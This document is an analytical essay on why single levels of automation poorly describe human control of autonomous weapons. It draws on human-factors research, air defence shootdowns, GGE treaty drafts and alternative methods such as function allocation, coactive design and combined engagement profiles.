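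Kaber nevertheless wanted to repair levels and keep using them. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) called for descriptive accounts of how people respond to different levels, which researchers could use to build more detailed frameworks for design. His example was a more detailed version of SAE's levels for cars. He proposed that at level 3, where SAE's system drives within set limits, the person should do more of the navigation and monitoring.

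Endsley defended levels, and her *Situation awareness and the future of automation* presents the level as one design choice within a larger model that also covers attention, trust and the operator's engagement. Her *From Here to Autonomy* describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators become less aware of the situation, and less likely to be able to take over, as a system becomes more automated and more reliable. A weapon designer who followed her approach would choose between consent and exception, then work separately on keeping the operator engaged while the system makes correct proposals for hours.

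In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the degree of automation model, arguing that simplifying it in some respects and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. A designer can use even a simple version to anticipate the lumberjack effect, but would need much more detail to estimate the effect's size for a particular weapon crew.

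Sheridan defended levels the most modestly. He doubted that dividing work between people and machines could become a science, and expected the design of large systems to depend mostly on "experience, art, and iterative trial and error". On this view, designers can still use levels to describe automation, but a navy could not use them to calculate how much of a missile defence to automate.

Jamieson and Skraaning urged their colleagues to consider abandoning levels. They doubted that Kaber's finer levels would help, because more detailed models need more data about human performance. Even five levels at each of four stages give 625 combinations (5⁴), and testing 12 people on each would take 7,500 participants for a single task. They quoted a researcher who predicted in 1985 that the necessary data would probably never exist. Kaber was reluctant to give up levels without a suitable replacement.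 Jamieson and Skraaning replied that this attitude hinders the search for one, and that critics don't need an alternative before rejecting a failed theory.

John Lee suggested that designers might gain more from looking at a system in several ways than from refining the question of which tasks go to the human and which to the machine.

### Bad predictions and bad guidance

The exchange involves two separate claims. One is that a designer who knows a system's level of automation cannot forecast how its operators will perform. The other is that levels don't help her decide what to build.

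The claim about prediction remains unsettled for weapon crews because it depends on experiments, and there is a dispute over students and professionals. The claim about guidance depends on what happens when people try to use levels in their work. Jamieson and Skraaning report two such attempts.

According to a 2013 report by an American aviation working group, several airlines had defined levels of automation for their pilots as a simple hierarchy. The airlines found in practice that no such hierarchy existed, because pilots can select the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in different combinations. They revised their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. A warship could present the same difficulty. If tracking, identification and firing can each be manual or automatic, there are eight combinations, but a hierarchy that automates one more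 function at each level includes only four of them.

The other attempt was in oil drilling. At a 2014 workshop, a software architect from the oilfield company Schlumberger said an industry group had spent five or six meetings reviewing levels, including Sheridan and Verplank's. He asked whether anyone in the audience found them useful, and nobody said yes. An informal poll at one workshop is weak evidence, and car makers have widely adopted SAE's levels. But Jamieson and Skraaning note that SAE keeps its levels tidy by leaving out functions such as automatic emergency braking. A similar scheme for weapons might omit software that aborts an attack when a bus appears, even though that function could save more lives than a change of level.

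Levels also don't cover some design questions. While planning highly automated nuclear plants, Jamieson and Skraaning had to consider whether operators should deal with many separate automated devices or with one program that coordinates them, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with the automation. Suppose two operators share a control station for eight armed aircraft. Both may know that the aircraft are at level 6, but if a countdown appears on only one screen, or each operator expects the other to respond, nobody may veto a wrongful attack.

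A model can predict errors accurately without showing a designer how to prevent them. Suppose reliable data showed that changing from management by consent to management by exception would raise wrongful attacks from two to five in every 100. The designer would have good reason to keep management by consent, but she would not know how to change the display to prevent the remaining two.

Sheridan and Verplank's scale contains no error rates, but it can prompt a designer to ask what the weapon will do if the operator doesn't respond. Kaber accepts that levels matter little for design if researchers cannot connect them with observed performance. That standard is sensible for anyone who relies on a level to show that a weapon is safe, but it is too strict for a checklist question, which is useful if it helps the designer notice that the aircraft will fire while its operator is asleep.

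## Why can a single level mislead a regulator?

A designer who misjudges what "approval" means can watch operators use the weapon and then change it. A regulator, such as a legislator, treaty negotiator or official who reviews new weapons, rarely gets that chance. She often has to rely on a government's statement that a weapon has a human "in the loop". From that statement she learns who acts last before the weapon fires, but not how much that person knew or whether other people had made the important decisions hours earlier. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that having a human "in the loop" isn't a legal requirement in the United States.

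### Two weapons on the same ladder

Weapon A is an armed drone flying over a contested district. Its software lists vehicles that look like enemy vehicles. An operator approves or rejects each one in about eight seconds because another soon follows.

Weapon B is a loitering munition that a commander wants to use against one truck-mounted radar. She and her staff spend two hours planning the attack. They restrict the munition to that model of radar, a 5-by-5-kilometre square of farmland, and a period of 25 minutes. After launch, nobody can contact it, and it attacks the first object that fits those restrictions.

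| | Weapon A | Weapon B |
|---|---|---|
| Human attention per target | 8 seconds | 2 hours |
| Evidence the person sees | A still image and a score | A day of video, a map of nearby houses, legal advice |
| Question the person answers | Does this look like an enemy vehicle? | Is this radar a lawful target, and is the likely harm to civilians acceptable? |
| Time from last human decision to impact | About 10 seconds | Up to 25 minutes |
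| What the person cannot know | What lies outside the image, and why the software listed the vehicle | What has changed since launch |
| Level on Sharkey's ladder | 2, or 3 if entries appear one at a time | 5 |
| Level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale | About 5 | 7 or higher |

A looks more controlled on both scales because a person accepts each target just before the attack. In B, software makes the final match between the profile and an object, although the commander expects only one such radar in the area. If the radar stood still and she entered its coordinates instead of a profile, B would arguably move from level 5 to level 1 on Sharkey's ladder, even though she would have studied the same evidence for the same two hours.

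A's operator and B's commander exercise different kinds of judgment. The operator recognises a shape in an image but has no time to ask whether the attack is worth the danger to people nearby, whom the image may not show. The commander has weighed that danger and could have chosen another weapon or waited. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* treats a commander's informed decision to use an autonomous weapon as an important part of human control.

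At the moment of impact, though, B's commander doesn't know where the radar is parked, who is standing beside it or whether its crew is trying to surrender. She can't even be sure that the munition has found the radar she studied rather than another of the same model. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz gives the real example of radar-seeking missiles, which nobody controls after launch and which may home in on a radar on a school or a hospital.

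Neither scale includes the numbers that determine which weapon makes more wrongful attacks. Suppose 5 of every 100 vehicles on A's list are not lawful targets, and the operator catches two of them. She approves the other 98, including three unlawful targets, so about 3 per cent of her attacks are wrongful. Suppose B's planning is faultless, but an event that would have made the commander call off the attack happens on average once every ten hours. The chance of such an event within 25 minutes is about 4 per cent (1 − e^(−25/600) ≈ 0.04).

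With these figures B is slightly worse, but that can change without either weapon changing level. If the commander cuts the time limit to 12 minutes, the chance falls to about 2 per cent and B is better. If A's operator gets enough time to catch four of the five wrong entries, A's rate falls to about 1 per cent and A is better again.

### The human role in air defence

Weapons much like Weapon A are already in service. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued the automated functions of 28 air defence systems and examined five occasions on which such systems shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. They chose air defence because the armed forces of at least 89 countries use it and campaigners for a treaty have mostly treated it as unproblematic. Operators can usually override these systems, and commanders limit where and when the systems can be used.

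Bode and Watts argue that the human role has shrunk in practice, even though humans formally keep control. Designers added automation through a series of small upgrades, and operators moved from controlling the weapon to monitoring it. Many of the close-in systems in the catalogue can go from detecting a target to engaging it in about six seconds. An operator has the same few seconds whether the rule requires her approval or gives her a veto. With so little time, Bode and Watts say, a requirement for approval can become in practice a veto with a time limit.

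The level of automation can be uncertain even for a well-studied weapon such as the Patriot missile system. One source describes its automatic mode as leaving the final launch decision to a person, which fits management by consent. According to another, the system can fire with no further human action once the operator has set it to "ready", which fits management by exception or a level with even less human involvement.

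The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence. That is far longer than six seconds, so lack of time can't be the whole explanation. The US Army had become so confident in the automatic mode that it had cut crews' training and experience. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision. The crew also knew too little about the system's weaknesses, including its tendency to misclassify aircraft, to overrule it.

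More formal human control does not guarantee a better decision. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. Its captain was fully in the loop and gave the order about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. He didn't know that the Aegis combat system had automatically changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft. His crew told him that the airliner was descending, while the system displayed it as climbing. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was also fully in the loop and had the same radar data, but he held his fire because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a fighter.

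Since 1987, a US statute has barred ballistic missile defences from using lethal force except by "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". According to Bode and Watts, nobody has defined that phrase. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for many years, says crews can satisfy the requirement with little more than a "warm body" at the control station.

After the 2003 accidents, commanders required Patriot crews to get specific permission from the Air Force before firing. Ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for that, so the requirement effectively took Patriot out of combat. A regulator who responds to weak control by adding another approval may get either an empty formality or an ineffective weapon.

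The study is good evidence that a person can hold the final decision without being able to make it well, but weaker evidence of how often that happens. Bode and Watts worked from public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and usually couldn't see the rules crews operate under. Their detailed cases are all failures, and they don't count the times an operator correctly stopped an attack. Among these cases, the level of human control over the launcher that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 remains uncertain, and the Iranian crew that shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020 was probably operating its system manually, with about ten seconds to interpret the radar.

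Bode and Watts also argue more broadly that armed forces have come to accept this reduced role as normal. They worry that diplomats will then write that role into a treaty by treating existing air defences as examples of adequate control.

### A pilot who never sees the target

Someone who concentrates on the operator may miss the people who made the decision. Merel Ekelhof makes this argument in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law blog. The post draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 people who work in targeting, and on her observation of military exercises.

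Her example is an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off the pilot receives a package with a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim point, an estimate of civilian harm and a recommended mix of weapons. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already vetted the target. The pilot flies to within range, and the bomb's computer suggests when to release it. The pilot presses the switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates by satellite. The pilot probably never sees the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or carry out a legal analysis.

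Although it seems to be a clear case of a human in the loop, a crewed aircraft with a pilot's thumb on the switch resembles a situation that Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, reject as inadequate. In that situation, a person presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness". The attack's level depends on whose work the regulator examines. If she looks only at the pilot, it belongs near the middle of Sharkey's ladder, beside weapon A. If she looks at the whole organisation, it belongs at level 1, because people deliberated about this particular compound.

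In military targeting, many people make critical decisions at different times, and some approve a target before anyone has chosen a weapon. Ekelhof calls this distributed control in her ICRC post. She suggests that regulators ask how the armed force as a whole controls targeting, rather than whether the pilot controls the bomb. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania has published a similar view, that human control includes the processes and doctrine around a weapon and extends beyond a single engagement.

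Air defence crews work under orders that set in advance when they may fire. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire at targets they have positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", at anything they have not identified as friendly. TheBlaze's *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* (2026), an opinion column, proposes applying these orders to autonomous weapons, with "hold" in a city and a looser order in a naval war zone with little civilian traffic. The same weapon would then work under very different restrictions without any change to its design. However, choosing the right order depends on the commander knowing what is in the area, and civilians may be present even during fighting, as when an airliner was over the Strait of Hormuz during a naval skirmish.

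Ekelhof is persuasive about where decisions happen, but her account reveals a weakness in distributed control. The pilot trusts the planners, the planners trust the intelligence staff, and each may assume that somebody else has checked for civilians. This division of labour works well for a fixed compound, but when a target appears during a mission, Ekelhof notes, the pilot may receive as little information as possible and may not even know what type of target it is.

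### Classifying a weapon by its operator's role

Just Security's July 2026 proposal would keep the three American categories of autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons, and clarify how they apply to current weapons. A weapon's category would depend partly on what the operator does, because a weapon is autonomous only if it can act alone and its users choose to let it. For example, the Ukrainian drones that struck Russian airfields in June 2025 could find and rank targets, adjust their flight after losing the radio link and detonate by themselves, but their operators still selected the final target groups on screen.

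Classifying weapons by how they are used, rather than by capability alone, lets a regulator distinguish between two units that fly the same drone when one unit approves every target and the other lets the software choose. But the class can then change with an order or a software setting, so the regulator has to know how each unit operates.

The proposal doesn't solve the problem of weapon A, which stays semi-autonomous however little time its operator has. Weapon B is harder to classify. Its commander selected a particular radar, which suggests a semi-autonomous weapon, but the munition can recognise only the radar's model, which suggests an autonomous one. If the radar drives away and the munition finds another, B raises the same difficulty as the drones searching for a scattered tank formation. According to Just Security, such a search arguably breaks the chain of human judgment, and it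 is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for an unlawful attack.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system. A review would then cover both the software that compiles A's list and the drone that fires. It would also be much harder to finish, because a new sensor or database anywhere in the chain might count as a change to the weapon.

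Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026) that lawmakers need to ask how autonomous a weapon is, rather than whether it is. That is a better question for A and B, as long as the answer isn't another single number.

### The case for a clear line

People who want a treaty to require human approval of each target have three replies to all this, and they are good ones.

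Judgment before launch cannot respond to changed circumstances, which was also Amoroso and Tamburrini's objection to the Dutch "wider loop". B's commander spent two hours on the radar, but that cannot protect a family that stops beside it ten minutes after launch. Bode and Watts agree that control at the point of use is decisive, and they warn that limits on where and when a weapon operates can fail to secure that control. But a late decision is useful only if the person making it can see what has changed. A's operator has the opportunity to notice the family, but the image may be too narrow to show them.

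Another reply is that a clear line is easier to verify. An inspector on a test range can check whether a weapon fires without a signal from its operator, and could check the same for real attacks using the engagement records that Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss. To judge whether B's commander deliberated properly, the inspector would need the intelligence, the legal advice and the estimate of civilian harm, which most governments would keep secret. This reasoning is plausible, but it rests more on logic than on evidence from past treaties, and weapon A would also pass the test for firing without a signal.

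A clear rule can take decision time into account. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends that Congress set a minimum decision window for autonomous lethal engagements. If the minimum were 30 seconds for every attack, A's eight-second approvals would break the rule, and a regulator could see this in the records. A ship's gun that has six seconds to stop a missile would also break the rule, unless the law exempted it. An operator could still spend the 30 seconds looking at something else, but she would have had the chance to think.

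The remaining objection is that a flexible standard may excuse weak control. A government criticized over a hurried operator could point to careful planning that outsiders are not allowed to inspect. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* warns that states might interpret a standard such as "appropriate care" too loosely. A 2026 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls "meaningful" overly vague and proposes "mindful" control, a word that seems just as easy to stretch. A vague standard may also be easy to drop. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a January 2026 Pentagon memo "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment.

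A regulator can reject "in the loop" as proof of control and still hold weapons to a firm standard. Bode and Watts want international law to require that the operator understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the system's choices and abort the attack. Weapon A would probably fail this standard because eight seconds is too short to question the system's choices, and weapon B would fail it because nobody can call the weapon back.

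## What can describe human control better than a single level?

A level of automation leaves out how much time an operator has, what she sees, and what other people decided before her. Engineers and lawyers have proposed several methods for recording these details. In most of them, an analyst divides an engagement into tasks and answers a set of questions about each.

### Who does the task and who answers for it

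Function allocation means dividing specific tasks and responsibilities between people and machines. Marc Canellas and Rachel Haga applied it to weapons in *Toward Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapons Systems Through Function Allocation* (2015). They thought existing definitions of human control were too vague for a designer to build from, and restated them in terms of who performs each function and who is responsible for it.

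In this literature, having authority over a function means carrying it out, which is narrower than engagement authority. Responsibility means answering for the outcome. If a machine carries out a function and a person answers for it, the two don't match, and the person has to monitor the machine. Part of an analysis of the hypothetical aircraft that hunts for a radar truck might look like this:

| Function | Authority | Responsibility | Extra work for the operator |
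|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a vehicle to the target profile | Software | Operator | Checking the match |
| Keeping the camera on the truck | Software | Operator | Checking that it is still the same truck |
| Approving the attack | Operator | Operator | None |
| Steering into range | Aircraft | Operator | Watching the area around the truck |

Suppose the operator repeats the three checks on each aircraft every 30 seconds, and each check takes five seconds. Checking one aircraft then takes 15 of every 30 seconds, and checking two takes all 30, leaving no time for approvals. In their 2014 requirements for effective function allocation, Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett say that each person or machine must be able to perform all its functions together, not just each one separately.

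A designer can remove a mismatch by giving the task back to the operator, or make it tolerable by making the check quicker. She could also assign responsibility to the commander who wrote the target profile, if the commander knows enough to bear it. Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, the expert group in Geneva, she could not resolve the mismatch by naming the software as responsible, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".

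The method shows that somebody has to monitor a function, but not whether the display makes monitoring possible. An analyst who uses it can also make the mistake that Dekker and Woods criticised, which is to assume that moving a task from one column to the other leaves the remaining tasks unchanged.

### Who depends on whom

Coactive design starts from tasks that people and machines do together. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Coactive Design* (2014), built it around three properties:

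- **Observability:** each partner can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge.
- **Predictability:** each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to rely on them.
- **Directability:** each can influence what the other does.

The analyst breaks a task into the abilities it requires. For each ability, she rates how well one partner could perform alone and whether the other could help, and then she swaps their roles. Johnson and colleagues use four colours for the ratings, from full ability to none. In words, the identification of the radar truck might produce this:

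| What the task requires | Software performs, operator helps | Operator performs, software helps |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting radio emissions | Software can do it; operator can't help | Operator can't do it |
| Recognising the truck's shape | Software makes some mistakes; operator can catch them | Operator can do it; software can speed it up |
| Noticing civilians nearby | Software can't manage alone; operator's help is essential | Operator can do it; software can point out movement |

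The design requirements come from these dependencies. To catch mistakes about the truck's shape, the operator must see which features the software matched (observability) and know what it will do if she disagrees (predictability). She must also be able to reject the match so that the software doesn't propose the same truck again a minute later (directability). A specification that calls only for management by consent could omit all three requirements.

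The table grows quickly as the analyst adds tasks and partners. It also describes only what each partner is able to do, not what it is permitted to do. If the software could do everything reliably, nothing in the table would justify keeping a person in the decision, although a commander might have a legal or moral reason to do so.

### The Pentagon advisers' three views

In 2012, the Defense Science Board told the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy and offered a reference framework as a replacement. Designers using the framework examine a system from three views. The first covers which cognitive functions people and machines perform at each echelon, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander. The second covers how that division changes between phases of the mission, and the third covers trade-offs, such as between an efficient plan and a thorough one.

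For the radar hunt, the view by echelon would show the commander's planning, which an analysis of the operator's screen would miss. The view by phase would show that the aircraft chooses its own route while searching but may need permission to approach the village. The framework guides what designers should discuss but includes no pass-fail test for a weapon, so two teams could apply it to the same aircraft and disagree about whether the operator has enough control.

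### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Red Cross committee (ICRC) developed an approach for governments. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, start from the problem that an autonomous weapon's user doesn't know exactly what it will strike, where or when. They ask four questions about control:

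- **Who** exercises it? The people who plan, decide on and carry out the attack.
- **Over what?** The use of the weapon in a specific attack, and the consequences.
- **When?** From the earliest studies of the weapon to the assessment after an attack, but above all during use.
- **How?** Through a combination of limits on the weapon, limits on its environment, and human supervision.

Limits on the weapon can restrict the types of target it attacks, where and for how long it operates, and the size of its effects. Limits on the environment mean using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out while it operates.

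A strong control measure of one kind can partly make up for a weak one of another kind. A munition that nobody can recall might be acceptable against warships far from civilian shipping, but over a town even a narrow target profile would not be enough. Boulanin and colleagues point out that an object's legal protection can change quickly with its use, and that technical features such as heat or shape don't reveal the change. They also insist that human involvement in earlier stages cannot replace control measures at the point of use. This goes further than Ekelhof's argument that control is distributed across the armed force.

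Their overall test requires users to have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in the particular environment and to exercise judgment and intent in the particular attack. An analyst can use this test to reject a plan in which nobody knows who lives in the search area. But "reasonable" needs interpretation, and the test sets no minimum time or maximum error rate.

Supervision can require more people than a designer hopes. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to operate robots safely:

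people = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

Under Murphy and Burke's formula, two aircraft with one payload each would need 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 people. The laboratory estimates of four or five vehicles per operator counted only the operator, whereas Murphy and Burke want different people to watch the targets, the surroundings and the machine. Their formula does not account for better automation, so it is more useful as a warning that staffing estimates can leave people out than as a rule.

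### What the Geneva experts agreed

The expert group in Geneva spent three years on its own list of measures. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use of autonomous weapons lawful. States should ensure it through measures that include the following:

- operating the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations and due regard for ethics
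- making sure that those responsible can anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of engagements
- preventing the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during use
- making sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself
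- keeping it within a defined perimeter and using it only against military objects

Governments changed the list before they adopted it in September 2026. By July, the list was paragraph 36 of the draft report and no longer included the restriction to military objects. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked for a version of that restriction to be restored, covering only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be taking children to school by the time a weapon detects it, whereas a tank is very unlikely to become a civilian object.

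Bonnie Docherty, speaking for Human Rights Watch on 1 September, urged states to keep the paragraph's main components. According to its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), one component was an assurance that only a human can change the weapon's target and mission parameters.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the adopted report affirms the need for human control and judgment to comply with international law. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on late changes that narrowed the report's scope to international humanitarian law and removed ethical considerations and references to design and development. The changes also removed the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. An operator has less basis for judgment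 when a system is unreliable or its behavior can't be explained.

The word order also seems to have changed. Docherty had asked states to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". In United Nations transcripts, Türkiye refers to "control and human judgment" a few hours before the adoption, and the group's chair uses the same phrase the following week. If the adopted paragraph has this order, a government could argue that only the judgment must be human and that software may exercise the control.

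The measure on mission parameters matters most for adaptive automation. It was still in the text, as paragraph 36(d), when Türkiye spoke. Türkiye said that the measure does not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a human authorised beforehand, and gave self-protection and navigation as examples. On that reading, a commander could authorise the system before take-off to switch from management by consent to management by exception when the operator was overloaded. Docherty's stricter description of the earlier draft seems to forbid this, if the approval rule counts as a mission parameter.

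The size of a change may also matter. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September session, the chair says his revised draft uses "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" were ambiguous. Removing the need for approval is surely a material change to an attack, but governments could still dispute whether it changes the mission's parameters.

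Governments also disagree on how much the measures bind them. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* describes an earlier revision that moved human judgment and control from the part on existing law to the part on obligations specific to these weapons. Türkiye, however, says the text neither sets new legal standards nor requires constant direct control. Russia says states should choose the forms and methods of control themselves. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* calls the document non-binding and reports that Washington sought flexibility on human judgment. The measures are therefore a useful checklist, but governments may rewrite them during the two further years of talks.

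### Command instead of control

Some researchers think "control" is the wrong goal. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They draw on Australian doctrine, in which command includes responsibility, decision-making and leadership, while control is narrower and concerns how subordinates carry out orders.

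Their model is mission command, in which leaders state what they want to achieve and how much risk they accept, and subordinates choose how to do it. A commander applying it to armed drones would set out her intent, the roles of people and machines, the rules and constraints, and how she will monitor progress. For the radar hunt, her intent might be to keep a corridor safe for transport aircraft until noon. A drone that could use this statement would not attack a broken-down radar that no longer threatened the corridor.

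The proposal makes the purpose of an attack explicit, which a target profile does not. But mission command depends on mutual trust and a shared understanding of the problem, and a subordinate officer can question an order or answer for a bad decision. Hepworth and colleagues rate machines "yes and no" on several of its principles. By Britain's 2011 definition, no existing weapon could understand a commander's intent. Until a weapon is shown to understand it, a commander who states only her intent gives up detailed limits and gains little. The four items are more useful when added to those limits.

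### One engagement as a combined profile

An analyst can combine these methods in one table. Suppose the hypothetical aircraft works under management by consent. Each proposal expires after three minutes, and the aircraft may need up to four minutes after approval to get into range. The commander has set the search area and target profile and delegated engagement authority to the operator. As before, authority means the power to decide.

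| Task | Who performs it | Who holds authority | Time available | Information shown | Means of intervention | What may change during use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Aircraft | Commander | 90 minutes | Map, live video | Recall the aircraft | Commander may shrink the area |
| Identify | Software, then operator | Operator | 3 minutes | Video, score, matched features | Reject the match | Nothing |
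| Approve | Operator | Operator | The same 3 minutes | Wide view, current orders | Refuse | Nothing |
| Move into range | Aircraft | Operator | Up to 4 minutes | Map only | None | Route |
| Fire and guide the missile | Aircraft | Operator | 25 seconds | Video | Divert it in the first 15 seconds | Nothing |
| Assess | Operator | Commander | 10 minutes | Video | Request another look | Nothing; a new strike needs new approval |

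The fourth row shows a serious fault. After the operator approves the attack, she sees only a map and cannot stop the aircraft for up to four minutes. A truck moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 2 kilometres in four minutes, enough to reach a market she has never seen. She regains video when the missile launches, which leaves her 15 seconds to notice the market and divert the missile.

The designer could keep the video on the screen, add an abort button, and require a new approval if the truck moves more than 200 metres. The aircraft would stay at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because it would still need the operator's approval.

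The last column covers adaptive automation. "Nothing" in the approval row means no workload trigger may start a countdown. A designer who wanted such a trigger would have to write it there, where the commander and the official reviewing the weapon could see it. The profile should also record whether a cancelled order reaches the firing software. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, it did not.

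### The price of more detail

This small profile has 36 entries. An aircraft approved for two types of target in three kinds of terrain might need six versions, or 216 entries, and many of those entries require evidence. To justify "3 minutes", someone has to test whether trained crews can examine a target in that time while doing their other work. An engineer can read the length of a countdown from the software, but it takes an experiment to establish whether an operator understands the matched features. Outsiders could check little of this if governments kept the evidence secret.

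Profiles are also harder to compare. If one drone gives its operator more time and another gives her a better abort button, neither is better on every row, and a total score would need the arbitrary weights that undermined averages of levels. A regulator can avoid ranking the drones by setting minimum requirements for particular entries, which both might meet or both might fail. For example, she could require a working abort whenever more than 30 seconds may pass between approval and launch.

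Little experimental evidence shows that any of these methods leads to safer weapons. Johnson's team at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition used coactive design in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 DARPA competition, and won. Its operators guided a simulated humanoid robot through tasks such as driving a vehicle and connecting a hose. The win shows that the method can help skilled engineers build a good interface, but competing teams differed in many other ways and the tasks did not involve choosing targets. Boulanin and colleagues based their recommendations on research and a two-day expert workshop, and Hepworth and colleagues illustrated theirs with a fictional scenario.

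No published experiment appears to have given one design team a required level and another a detailed profile, and compared how often crews attacked the wrong targets with the resulting weapons. The argument for profiles is therefore mainly that they can reveal faults, such as the four minutes without video, before anyone builds the weapon. This works only if the entries are accurate under working conditions. An entry of "3 minutes" may be accurate for an operator with one aircraft but badly wrong once her commander gives her a second.
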